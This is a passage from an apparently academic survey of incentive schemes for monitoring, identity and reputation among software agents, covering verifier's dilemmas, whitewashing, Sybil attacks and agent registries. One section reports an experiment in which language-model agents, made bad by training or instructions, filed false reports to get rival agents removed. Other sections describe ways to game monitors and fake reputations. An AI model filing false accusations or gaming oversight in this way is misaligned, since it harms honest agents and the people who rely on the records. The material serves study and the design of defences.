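(1 − *p*)κ = 1, or *p* = 1 − 1/κ

The system should check half of all posts if a bad post is worth 2, and three quarters if it is worth 4.

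An indifferent author might submit any share of bad posts, so the designer picks a tolerable share, β\*, and sets the reward at 1/β\*. If that share is 5%, the reward is 20 tokens, and a check again earns one token on average. To keep members near 5%, the system announces that it will set the checking rate to 1 − β\*/(βκ), where β is the share of bad posts so far. If a bad post is worth κ = 2 and β rises to 10%, the system checks 75% of posts, and cheating earns 0.5 on average. If β falls to 4%, it checks 37.5%, and cheating earns 1.25.

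Alechina and colleagues prove that this too is an approximate equilibrium, in which 5% of submissions are bad. Checks catch half of these, so 2.5% of submissions still get posted in breach of the rule. The designer can make the tolerated share arbitrarily small, but the reward grows as the share shrinks. At one bad post in a thousand, the reward is 1,000 tokens, and in a system with 2,000 tokens at most two members at a time can hold enough to pay it. Very low violation rates therefore require a very large system or a way to spread the payment over many members.

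### Giving monitors something to find

Designers of blockchains, shared public records with no central owner, face the same difficulty when members check one another's computations. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) state it as a theorem in *It Takes Two*, under its usual name, the Verifier's Dilemma. *opML* (2024), a design for checking machine-learning results, shows how a cheat can exploit it. If a check costs *C*, catching a cheat earns *R* and missing one costs *L*, then according to *opML* a rational monitor never checks when the chance of cheating is below *C*/(*R* + *L*).

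Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, worked out the equilibrium when the reward for catching a cheater comes from the cheater's forfeited deposit. In their example, a check costs $1, the deposit is $1 million, a monitor that misses a false claim loses $100,000, and a successful cheater steals $1 billion. About one claim in 1.1 million is then false, and a single monitor checks 99.9% of the time. Raising the deposit to $1 billion, and the reward with it, would make false claims much rarer, so the monitor would have less to find and would check only half the time. With twelve monitors, each checks about 44% of the time. The chance that at least one checks is still 99.9%, but false claims become nearly four times as common.

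One remedy is to plant violations. TrueBit, which Teutsch and Reitwießner designed, occasionally requires a member to submit a wrong answer, pays it for doing so, and offers a large prize to whoever finds the error. Monitors must be unable to predict which answers are planted. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) raises the practical objections that monitors may check only members close to the operator if only those members plant errors, and that somebody has to cover the deposits that the planted errors forfeit.

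Mamageishvili and Felten instead propose requiring monitors to publish their own results at random times. A monitor has to do the computation to find out whether its turn has come. *Looking for Attention* (2025) analyses similar random tests and finds that monitors stay attentive if monitoring costs no more than the penalty for missing a test multiplied by the chance of being tested. If monitoring costs 1 per round and a monitor is tested in one round out of 200, the penalty has to be at least 200. Random tests are easier to arrange than planted errors, but they again require a penalty that a monitor cannot escape by leaving.

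### Newcomers, departures and simulations

The token scheme lets agents join and leave. Newcomers start with no tokens, because an agent given a starting balance could spend it on posts, leave without checking anything and return under another name for a fresh balance. A member that does not respond when it is due to post or pay a reward counts as having left. The others remove it from their lists, and if it owed a reward, the lottery picks another payer.

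Arrivals and departures also change the average number of tokens per member, so the system sometimes multiplies every balance by the same factor. If 500 newcomers with no tokens join 1,000 members who hold 2,000 tokens in total, the average falls from 2 to 1.33, and multiplying by 1.5 restores it. This does not help newcomers who still have no tokens.

The theorems apply to very large systems, so Alechina and colleagues ran simulations to find out how large a system needs to be. They gave members an average of two tokens, a threshold of 5 and a 20% chance of submitting a bad post. In each run they compared the share of members holding each number of tokens with the share the theory predicts.

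- With 1,000 members, the distance between the two distributions stayed below 0.005 over a million rounds. With 100 members it stayed below 0.05.
- Even when every member started with either no tokens or nine, the system settled down after about five rounds per member.
- When five members paid one token each towards a reward, instead of one member paying all five, the system was still stable, but it settled into a different distribution in which more members had no tokens.

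These results show that the tokens keep circulating, but not that members are better off checking, because every simulated member followed the threshold strategy. There is some reason to doubt that they are better off. The scheme adapts an earlier design for file sharing, in which the member who did the work received the requester's token, so a member who refused to work soon had nothing to spend. Here, posting fees go to random members. A member who never checks still receives about as many tokens in fees as a typical member spends on posting, and it never has to pay a reward while its balance is below 1/*b*. Alechina and colleagues argue that sufficiently patient members will check anyway, but they only sketch the proof. A party with many names could also collect fees under each. Paying the fee to the monitor would remove this free income, but monitors would then earn tokens without checking.

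### When nobody can prove a violation

The scheme assumes that every member can check every other, that signatures reliably show who submitted a post, and that a monitor can prove a violation to everyone with almost no effort. The last assumption is reasonable when the violation is a copied image, but it fails for a rule that encyclopedia articles must be balanced, because members may honestly disagree about borderline cases.

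*Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) replaces the single monitor with a randomly chosen committee that votes. Tokens pass between the post's author and each monitor depending on whether the monitor voted with the majority, a technique called *peer prediction*. If one post in five is bad, a monitor's payments are roughly as follows.

| The monitor's vote | Majority agrees | Majority disagrees |
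|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0 | −1 |
| Unacceptable | +4 | −1 |

A monitor that always votes "acceptable" without checking the post loses 0.2 tokens a post on average. One that always votes "unacceptable" gains 4 tokens a fifth of the time and loses 1 otherwise, so it averages almost zero. One that checks each post and rarely misjudges it earns about 0.8 tokens a post.

Suppose each monitor misjudges one post in ten. A committee of ten then accepts about one bad post in 6,800 and, because a tie counts as rejection, rejects about one good post in 600. To save effort, the system can start with five monitors and call five more only if fewer than four agree. This takes about 5.4 monitors on average and accepts about one bad post in 1,800. Committees also have a maximum size, because the post must be worth more than the monitors' combined effort.

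In this version, nobody deliberately breaks the rule in equilibrium, as long as members judge posts accurately enough and cheating is not too profitable. This is consistent with the impossibility proof because honest authors still submit some bad posts by mistake, so monitors always have something to find. These mistakes serve the same purpose as TrueBit's planted errors. Perfect deterrence is therefore impossible only where honest members hardly ever make mistakes.

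Under peer prediction, monitors can all vote "acceptable" without looking and lose no tokens, because their votes agree. Alechina and colleagues expect members to avoid this because most of them want the rules enforced. That may well be true of an encyclopedia's volunteers, but it is less likely among rival traders.

Neither version of the scheme covers most of a protocol's rules. The proofs in the 2018 paper apply to rules that forbid a single act or its result, and the paper leaves multi-step protocols to future work. A monitor in the fish market could earn a reward for finding a bid of zero, but the theorems don't cover a bidder who has taken the fish and not yet paid.

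### Coalitions and saboteurs

Members might also collude. An author could submit a bad post in the hope that the lottery picks a friend, who would approve it without looking. If 101 of 1,000 members belong to a coalition, the lottery picks a friend about 10% of the time, which is too often if the system tolerates only 5% of bad posts. Requiring two monitors to agree that a post is clean lowers the chance to (100 × 99)/1,000², or about 1%. Alechina and colleagues expect that three monitors would be enough in practice. A coalition could instead submit bad posts so that a friend collects the reward. This isn't profitable either, because a coalition member is as likely to be picked to pay the reward as to earn it.

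These defences need a fair lottery. The members can run one themselves with an algorithm that gives each of them an equal chance and no reason to deviate. They can also keep the accounts themselves. Each member records every balance, and they regularly compare their records, but the whole system stops if two members disagree about a balance.

Nobody profits from stopping the system, so self-interested coalitions have no reason to lie about balances. But a single malicious member can stop it with one false report. To prevent this, members could use *Byzantine agreement*, a family of methods for settling on a common record even if some participants lie. These methods work if fewer than a third of the members are malicious, or with any number of malicious members if messages carry secure signatures. Alechina and colleagues think the rest of the scheme would still work with a few malicious members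 but have not proved it.

### False reports by language-model agents

Monitors in the token scheme care only about tokens and their own posts, but real competitors may also gain when a rival gets into trouble. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested what language-model agents do when they can report one another. Their agents competed for votes on social media posts, for chatbot users, or for fish in a shared lake. Half were bad agents, which the researchers had either trained on unrelated harmful material, such as insecure code, or instructed to win at all costs.

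At first, any report removed its target for the rest of the run. In the social media and chatbot settings, the trained bad agents filed many false reports against rivals without being taught to, and good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. In the lake setting, the same agents reported mostly real violations, probably because other agents' overfishing reduced their own catch.

Ye and Steinhardt then compared five rules for handling reports. The scores below are for the trained bad agents. A score of 1 means the rule did no better than chance at removing violators and sparing the rest, and higher is better.

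| Rule | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Remove the agent only if a small model confirms the report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| As above, but remove the reporter if the model rejects the report | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Weight reports by the reporter's record before checking them | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| As above, with rising penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

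Removing false accusers worked best in all three settings when the researchers told bad agents to abuse the reports. Among the chatbots, removing false accusers did worse than chance because honest reporters and the small model both made mistakes. Rising penalties were the safest choice and ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent.

Under that rule, each agent's reports start with a weight of 2/3, just enough for a single report to trigger a check. If the penalty factor is 3, one false report lowers the weight to 1/3, so a check requires at least one more report. A second false report lowers it to 1/6. Accurate reports raise the weight, but each further false report is penalized more heavily than the last, so an agent cannot keep its influence by mixing true reports with false ones.

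The experiment did not include payments for accurate reports, which Ye and Steinhardt suggest as future work, and no agent could join or return during a run. In an open system, a reporter whose weight had fallen to 1/6 could restore it to 2/3 by rejoining under a new name.

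## Leaving and returning under a new identity

*Whitewashing* means leaving after misconduct and re-entering under a new identity, as a reporter might do to restore its standing. Bidder 1, who took the fish and disconnected before paying, could do this by returning the next morning as Bidder 7. In a *Sybil attack*, one party operates many identities that appear to be separate members. To raise the price, an auctioneer might secretly run its own bidder and have it answer Yes whenever exactly one honest bidder does.

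A whitewasher uses identities one after another, which makes the system's records useless, while a Sybil attacker uses several at the same time, which distorts anything that depends on counting members, such as votes, committees and reviews. Both are easy where an identity is only a cryptographic key, because such identities cost almost nothing, as *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) points out. But a remedy for one may not work for the other. If a market allowed each party only one active name, the auctioneer could not run a false bidder, but Bidder 1 could still drop its name and take a new one. If newcomers had to wait a month before trading, Bidder 1 would lose a month's business, but an attacker could register fifty names on the same day and trade under all of them a month later.

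### What exit does to punishment

Deterring a violation worth 10 required a loss of at least 20 when the monitor caught half of all violations, but an agent that can leave may never lose that much. Let *V* be the value of its current identity, meaning the profit it expects to make under that name. Let *V*₀ be the value of a fresh identity and *c* the cost of re-entry. If the market imposes a sanction *S*, the agent can accept it and keep *V* − *S*, or leave, return and have *V*₀ − *c*. It will leave if that is worth more, so the largest loss the market can impose is

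*V* − *V*₀ + *c*

With *V* = 30, *V*₀ = 25 and *c* = 1, this comes to 6. A fine of 20 would make the agent leave. With a 50% chance of detection, a loss of 6 deters only violations that gain the agent 3 or less, and even a perfect monitor could deter only those that gain it up to 6.

To reach 20, the market could raise the cost of re-entry from 1 to 15, or treat newcomers so badly that a new identity is worth 11 instead of 25. Either way, an honest newcomer's prospects (*V*₀ − *c*) fall from 24 to 10. The market can avoid harming newcomers only by making an established identity more valuable or by relying on something the agent cannot take with it when it leaves, such as a deposit or a principal whom a court can reach.

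### Why newcomers pay their dues

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) works out how much cooperation a community can sustain when new names are free. In each period of its model, players meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats.

| | The other cooperates | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A player who cooperates earns | 1 | −1 |
| A player who cheats earns | 2 | 0 |

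After each period, a share α of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can see the full record of every name, but nobody can tell a newcomer from an old player with a new name. Players also occasionally do the opposite of what they intend.

If names were permanent, players could cooperate nearly all the time by cheating anyone who had broken the rules in the previous period. A player who broke the rules would gain 1 and then lose 2. This no longer works when players can change names freely, because the offender returns as a newcomer and the others cooperate with it. If the players instead agreed to cheat forever once anybody had cheated, they would deter deliberate cheating, but a single mistake would end cooperation permanently, and in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every period.

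Making newcomers "pay their dues" does work. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer has to cooperate while the veteran cheats. A public random signal limits this to just enough periods to make whitewashing unprofitable. If one player in ten leaves after each period, dues apply in about 58.5% of periods.

1. A veteran who cheats out of turn gains 1.
2. It has a 90% chance of still being in the game next period, when it will have to return as a newcomer.
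3. If dues apply, being a newcomer instead of a veteran costs it 1.9 on average. It loses 2 if it meets a veteran, and misses a gain of 1 if it meets another newcomer.
4. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.585 × 1.9 ≈ 1, which cancels the gain.

Average earnings per period are 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each period. When α is 0.1, this is about 0.95, compared with 1 under full cooperation. The loss falls on honest newcomers, who each lose about 1.05 in their first period and get back about half of that later by collecting dues from others. A player who stays ten periods has a small net loss, but one who stays for a single period recovers nothing. Dues reduce earnings more in more open systems, where players leave more often. If one player in five left each period, the community would lose 11% of its potential earnings instead of 5%.

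Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population with rare mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than one in which veterans cheat newcomers, as long as fewer than 30% of players leave each period. Veterans must expect enough more than newcomers to make it unprofitable to cheat and return under a new identity. The community cannot limit the newcomers' disadvantage to periods that follow misconduct, because in a large population someone is always making a mistake, and one more act of cheating hardly changes how the next newcomers fare. The community loses least when veterans cheat newcomers, since the newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains 1, for a net loss of 1. If two newcomers cheated each other, being new would also become less attractive, but the community would lose 2.

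Real communities had already used milder restrictions on newcomers. Some eBay sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and when people traded game cards by post, the one without a reputation sent first. Alechina and colleagues' rule that newcomers start with no tokens has a similar effect.

The assumption that players make mistakes suits language-model agents well, but the assumption that everyone can see an accurate record of all past behaviour is much less realistic. If the record showed only 70% of cheating, dues would have to apply in about 84% of periods to deter cheating. If it showed less than about 58%, even dues in every period would not be enough.

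### How much a new name should cost

A system can charge for names instead of mistreating newcomers. In *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, Feldman and Chuang calculated the charge needed to deter whitewashers in a population where more successful strategies spread. Their whitewasher always cheats and takes a new name after every interaction. Its opponents play tit-for-tat, which cooperates with strangers and then copies the other player's last move. Mutual cooperation earns each player 3 and cheating a cooperator earns 5, so a whitewasher earns 5 in every round and its strategy spreads. Cooperating with strangers only some of the time does not stop the spread.

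Charging for each identity deters players from cheating and returning under a new name if the charge is greater than (5 − 3)/*w*, where 5 − 3 is what a player gains by cheating once and *w* is the probability of another round. With *w* = 0.9, the charge must be more than about 2.2. If it is above 4, even a player who always cheats does better to keep its old name.

Feldman and Chuang also studied agents that share records, always help members with a good record, and help strangers with some probability. These agents can defeat whitewashers only if that probability is below one half. Designers should not rely on the exact figure, because it comes from the assumption that half of the honest agents start with a good record. An agent also damages its own record when it refuses to help a whitewasher. Friedman and Resnick avoid this problem by recording a veteran's mistreatment of a newcomer as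 legitimate.

Kamei (2015), in *Endogenous Reputation Formation*, found that a much smaller charge can work on people. In his laboratory experiment, 236 people played in groups of four and were randomly paired within their group each round. Two players who cooperated earned 25 points each, and one who cheated a cooperator earned 30. In some versions, players could hide their identification number before a round, which kept their choice off the record.

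| Who could see the record | Charge for hiding | How often players hid | Cooperation compared with no option to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners only | None | 39.5% | 31.9 points lower |
| Partners only | 2 points | 3.3% | No significant difference |
| The whole group | None | 30.0% | 18.6 points lower |
| The whole group | 2 points | 2.9% | No significant difference |

Players who hid their number cooperated at most 12.5% of the time. Cheating in a single round was still profitable despite the charge for hiding, since a player could pay 2 points to gain 5. Kamei suggests the charge made hiding more suspicious, because a player who paid to hide probably had a reason.

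This result is encouraging, but it does not show that a small entry fee would be enough in an open system. Kamei's players could see when a partner was hiding, and only those who hid had to pay. In a market, a returning cheat looks like any other newcomer, so both have to pay the fee, and payment does not help others tell them apart.

### Many identities at once

Charging for names also makes Sybil attacks more expensive, but a wealthy attacker can still buy as many names as it needs. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines whether a system can ensure that separate names belong to separate parties when no central body certifies them. In Douceur's model, members know one another only through messages. A member can verify that two names belong to different parties only by testing them with a task that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time one computer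 needs to solve one. Douceur proves four limits on such tests.

1. An attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as 1,000 members.
2. If a member tests newcomers at different times, an attacker can present any number of names, because it can use the same computer for each test in turn.
3. If a member accepts anyone for whom ten existing members vouch, ten colluding members can vouch for as many false names as they like.
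4. If the members who vouch do not all run their tests at the same time, even the weakest attacker can present several names. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers required, it can get 100 names by showing a different one to each group of ten.

Without a certifier, a system can prevent Sybil attacks only if all members have nearly equal resources, they all test every identity at the same time, and the number of members who must vouch for a new identity exceeds the number of dishonest members. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for any large system. Testing everyone at once is especially impractical when members join and leave while the system runs.

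Some systems that appear to have no certifier depend on one indirectly. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified members by their internet addresses, and so relied on whoever allocated those addresses. An A2A client that recognises agents by their web domains relies in the same way on domain registrars, which will sell one customer any number of domains.

False identities cause problems well beyond false bidding. For example, basic Byzantine agreement methods require that fewer than one third of members be malicious, but they count each identity as a member, even if one operator controls several. In a market with 60 honest members, one operator with 30 identities is enough to defeat these methods.

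A recent public registry shows how common false identities can become. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed blockchain registries where anyone can list an agent and its clients can rate it. The system went live on Ethereum in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined its records on three blockchains up to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
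|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file and a working address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid reviews after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or destroying a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

On Ethereum, 446 transactions registered nearly half of all agents, and a single transaction could register as many as 182. The registry bars owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can easily do so from another account. Xiong and colleagues identified Sybils from coordinated behaviour, so they may have flagged some honest reviewers and missed some false ones. Even so, if an agent can buy both a new name and a convincing record for a few cents, as the costs in the last row suggest, *V*₀ is almost equal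 to *V* and *c* is almost zero, so the market can impose hardly any loss as punishment.

One person can run many agents without mounting a Sybil attack, as long as everyone knows who runs them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. That is about 88 agents per person, which would be harmful if they voted as 88 separate members.

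A system can also limit the gain from false names instead of trying to exclude them. *AgentValve* (2026) does this by making payments depend on links of trust, each with a maximum amount. If honest members' links to a group of false names add up to $50, the group can take at most $50, however many names it contains. But an honest newcomer with no links cannot earn much either.

### Remedies and what they cost

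| Remedy | Who may be kept out | Loss of privacy | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | Poor or occasional users | Little, if members can pay anonymously | Whoever sets the fee |
| One irreplaceable identifier per person | Anyone who cannot or will not prove who they are | Others can link everything a person does within one system | The single issuer |
| Certified legal identity | Anyone without accepted documents, or with a good reason to stay anonymous | The certifier, and perhaps every partner, knows who the member is | The certifiers, who can refuse or revoke |
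| Binding each agent to its principal | Principals who do not want to answer for their agents | Others can link all of a principal's agents | Whoever keeps the register of principals |

An entry fee is the simplest remedy, but it affects rich and poor members differently. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, paying a given sum hurts a wealthy player only a hundredth as much as a poor one. If one player in ten leaves each period, the fee would have to be about 111 to stop wealthy players from cheating and returning, but taking part is worth only about 10 in total to a poor player. Similarly, a fee high enough to deter a bank's agent could exclude a hobbyist's. The system could share the fees among existing members, but those who left early would not get their money back, and others might stay just to collect.

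Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once for a given system. Their method hides the identifier even from its issuer.

1. A member writes a new name on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real name.
2. The issuer checks that this person has not had an identifier before, then signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the sheet.
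3. The member takes out the sheet and uses it to prove that the new name is genuine.

In practice, encryption replaces the envelope. The issuer learns that the person has an identifier but not which one, provided that the person waits a random time before using it. People can still join under ordinary names, but other members distrust them, so honest members choose irreplaceable identifiers. In the model, this restores almost full cooperation without dues or large fees.

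The method relies on a central certifier, the issuer, so it is not an exception to Douceur's result. There must also be only one issuer, since two that did not share records could each give the same person an identifier. Someone has to decide how widely each identifier applies. An identifier for all online markets would make members more accountable than one for the fish market alone, but it would let others connect activities that a person wants to keep separate. A member who had been unjustly sanctioned could never start again under a new identifier, so irreplaceable identifiers need a reliable system of appeals.

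World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, now offers something similar for agents. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes a test version, released in March 2026, that lets an agent prove that a unique person stands behind it without revealing who. One person can authorise several agents, but according to an article on MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, websites can recognise that they belong to the same person. A vaccination centre could then allow one appointment per patient, however many agents the patient used. The test version requires people to have their eyes scanned by World's device, the Orb. An engineer at the World Foundation told DL Research that later versions will accept other proof, such as passports with a chip. Neither form of proof can stop people from renting out their identifiers, a danger that Friedman and Resnick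 had noted.

### Binding an agent to its principal

A principal can delete an agent and start an identical one in seconds, so a sanction on the agent's name alone achieves little. If violations are recorded against the principal, replacing the agent does not erase them. South and colleagues (2025), in *Position: AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, argue that agent governance should prioritize this link between person and agent, and that developers can build it on the login systems the web already uses. The link has to establish on whose behalf the agent acts and how much authority it has received. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) treats these as separate questions.

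A2A establishes neither, since agents declare their own identity on their agent cards, as *AIP* (2026) notes. Other organisations are building parts of the link for payments. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists Google's AP2 and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which proves an agent's identity to merchants.

Researchers have proposed stricter schemes. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes verifying the legal entity behind an agent before anyone can register it, using a cryptographic proof that need not reveal the underlying documents. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a credential that ties each agent to a responsible person, partly so that the owner cannot later deny responsibility for the agent's actions.

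There is still no common standard for identifying agents. NIST, the American standards institute, warns in *Back to the Future* that many people share their own passwords with agents. A shop then cannot tell the agent from its user, and nobody can later show which of them placed an order. NIST wants every agent to have its own identifier with a verifiable link to its user or operator. Companies can do much of this with existing technology, but work on consumers' agents is at an early stage.

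In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task. Short-lived credentials limit the damage if somebody steals them, but giving a member a new identity for every task builds in whitewashing unless each identity can be traced to the same principal. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST summarizes them on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and is still inviting comments there.

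### What a verified name does not prove

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* states that registration cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless. A verified name also does not show that the agent has the same owner as before, because ERC-8004 identities are transferable. A dishonest buyer could acquire an agent with an excellent record and use that record to commit one large fraud.

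The program behind the name may also have changed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that agents cannot transfer, and a new check whenever an agent or its underlying model changes. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes including the software version in the identity. Other members could then see that a seller's record came from an earlier version, but they would still have to decide how much of the earlier version's reputation the new one deserves.

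Even a known principal may not have authorised a particular act. If a restaurant's agent hires a purchasing agent, which hires a bidder, the bidder may have a valid name but no authority to spend the restaurant's money. *AI Identity* (2026) found no deployed protocol that can prove which person authorised an action after three or four such handovers.

A principal can also whitewash. If a market certifies companies, the owner of a disgraced company can register another and send a new agent under its name. The cost of re-entry, *c*, is then the cost of setting up a company. This is far more than a few cents, but it will not deter somebody who has just stolen a million dollars unless the certifier also records who owns each company.

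## Reputation and deposits as security for good behaviour

In the running example, an agent that can cheat and return under a new name loses at most 6, but deterring it requires a loss of 20. To make up the missing 14, the market could keep records that bring honest agents extra business, which would make the agent's present name worth more. It could also take a deposit from the agent and keep it after a violation.

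A good record is an asset because it attracts buyers. A fish seller with ten years of satisfied buyers gets more orders than an otherwise identical seller who opened yesterday, and it risks losing those extra orders whenever it sells rotten fish. How well this risk deters cheating depends on what the record contains and how much the seller could steal from buyers who trust it.

### What a record has to contain

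*Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) works out how little a record can contain and still support cooperation. In its model, players in a very large population meet in random pairs, and newcomers constantly replace those who leave. Each player sees its partner's record but not the records of the partner's earlier partners. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each, and two who cheat earn 0. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 1 + *g*, and the victim loses *l*. Clark and colleagues look for rules under which almost everybody cooperates when players stay for a long time and records contain few errors.

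Suppose first that a record shows only the player's own acts. The entry "cheated" then looks the same whether the victim was honest or a known cheat, so a player who punishes a cheat by cheating it damages its own record. If *g* is at least as large as *l*, everybody always cheats in the only strict equilibrium, meaning one in which every player strictly prefers its own choice. This is true of the game that Friedman and Resnick used to study cheap names, where *g* = *l* = 1.

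When *l* > *g*, records of a player's own acts can support nearly full cooperation if *g* < 1 or *l* > *g* + *g*². With *g* = 2, for example, the victim's loss from being cheated, *l*, must exceed 6. If neither condition holds, everybody again cheats, at least in strict equilibria where no pair of partners would both prefer another stable outcome.

These restrictions disappear if the record also shows what the partner did. Players can then cooperate with anyone in good standing and cheat anyone who isn't. A player loses its good standing if its record shows a round in which only one of the two players cheated, and regains it after a set number of rounds of mutual cheating. Others can now see from the record when a player cheated to punish a cheat. Clark and colleagues compare eBay, where a buyer cannot see how a seller's past partners behaved, with Airbnb, where users can also look up the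 feedback that someone left for others.

The problem is easier to solve if a market's members can refuse to deal. Nobody gains by turning away an honest partner, so the record need not penalise refusals, and a list of each member's own acts is enough. This suits the fish market, where a bidder can ignore an auctioneer with a bad record. But players in this model start in good standing and cannot rejoin with an empty record. If a cheat could do so, the market would also need something like the dues that Friedman and Resnick's newcomers pay.

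Another drawback of refusing to deal with an agent is that it stops the supply of evidence about that agent. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, found this in simulations of Cairn, a service where agents look up a tool or another agent before using it and rate it afterwards. They measured how well the scores identified agents that always gave wrong answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The result was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured partners with higher scores. It fell to 0.07 when they used only partners above a fixed cut-off, because hardly any agents tried the bad ones often enough to identify them. A market therefore needs some members to keep giving small jobs to agents with poor scores.

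Cairn reports a score and a separate measure of confidence. An agent that nobody has rated gets a score of 0.5 with zero confidence, and a single worst-possible rating lowers the score only to 0.458. Ratings lose half their weight every three days, which keeps scores current but also lets a cheat recover its standing by waiting. In the simulations, agents that turned bad after a good start gradually came back into use as their ratings lost weight, and other agents had to catch them again. False ratings did little harm while honest raters were in the majority, but the scores failed abruptly as the number of dishonest raters approached the number of honest ones.

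A single score can also hide what an agent is good at. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, warn that an agent may behave very differently across subjects, so it could earn trust in one and abuse it in another. For example, a hundred accurate translations are weak evidence that an agent will return a customer's money.

### Records and payments in use: ERC-8004, ERC-8183 and x402

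Developers have started to build this kind of market on blockchains, with separate standards for reputation, jobs and payments.

- *ERC-8004* handles reputation. Alongside its registries of agents and ratings, it provides for a third that would store independent checks of agents' work.
- *ERC-8183*, proposed in February 2026, defines an escrow for jobs. The client pays in advance, the provider submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether the provider gets the money or the client gets it back.
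- *x402*, launched in May 2025, handles payments. A server answers an agent's request with the web's long-unused code 402, "Payment Required", and its terms. The agent signs a payment in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and a go-between called a facilitator submits it to the blockchain and covers the fee.

Ratings are almost useless in practice, although a client could in principle check an agent's ratings, put the payment in escrow and rate the result. Besides the false reviewers described in the previous section, Xiong and colleagues found that at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had made any payment of the type that x402 uses. The registry for independent checks was not yet running on any of the three blockchains.

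The registry also lets reviewers enter almost any number. On Base, 730 entries recorded an agent's revenue in the field that others used for ratings. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one entry of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this, but a single extra rating of 100 would still lift the median agent's average above 90 on each network.

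Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians, limiting each reviewer's influence, and making reviewers put up money that they lose if someone successfully disputes the rating. They also want each rating to refer to a real payment or task, but payments are weaker evidence than they seem because an owner can pay itself.

In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often this may be happening by tracing 136.7 million x402 payments on Base over the 280 days to 23 June 2026. The payments totalled $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each.

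| What the trail of money shows | Share of payments |
|---|---|
| The payer paid itself, or the money only circulated within a closed group | 21.20% |
| Payer and recipient belonged to the same linked group of accounts | 63.78% |
| The recipient was outside any group linked to the payer | 15.02% |

The first row is clearly artificial and accounts for 54% of the value. The second is ambiguous, because a legitimate company that manages wallets for many customers' agents would produce similar transaction records. Ling and colleagues conclude that independent trade was worth at least $187,861, the amount that reached services they could name, and at most $20.3 million. Some of the use is real, and according to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), companies such as Stripe and Cloudflare have built x402 into their products. But the number of payments is a very poor measure of how much agents buy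 from strangers.

Requiring a payment before each rating would therefore not stop self-promotion. An owner could pay its own agent from a second account, rate it, then return the money and repeat the process, with the facilitator covering the fee each time. A registry would have to discount payments between linked accounts, but a careful owner could hide the link by funding the accounts separately.

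### When a good reputation tempts an agent to cheat

Even an accurate record may fail to keep an agent honest. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an agent whose reputation has two parts. The *level*, F, is how good its ratings are, and the *maturity*, M, is how much evidence supports them. Both lie between 0 and 1. The amount of business the agent gets, v(F, M), rises with each of them and is zero if either is zero. In the numerical examples v = √(F × M), so an agent with excellent ratings (F = 0.9) but a thin record (M = 0.1) gets 0.3, while one with the same ratings and a long record (M = 0.9) gets 0.9.

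In each period the agent chooses between two courses.

1. It can work honestly. It earns a fee *f* on each unit of business and decides how much to spend on quality, which affects its future ratings.
2. It can make a one-time grab. It seizes a share θ of the business that clients have entrusted to it, pays a cost *c* to re-enter, and starts again with almost no reputation.

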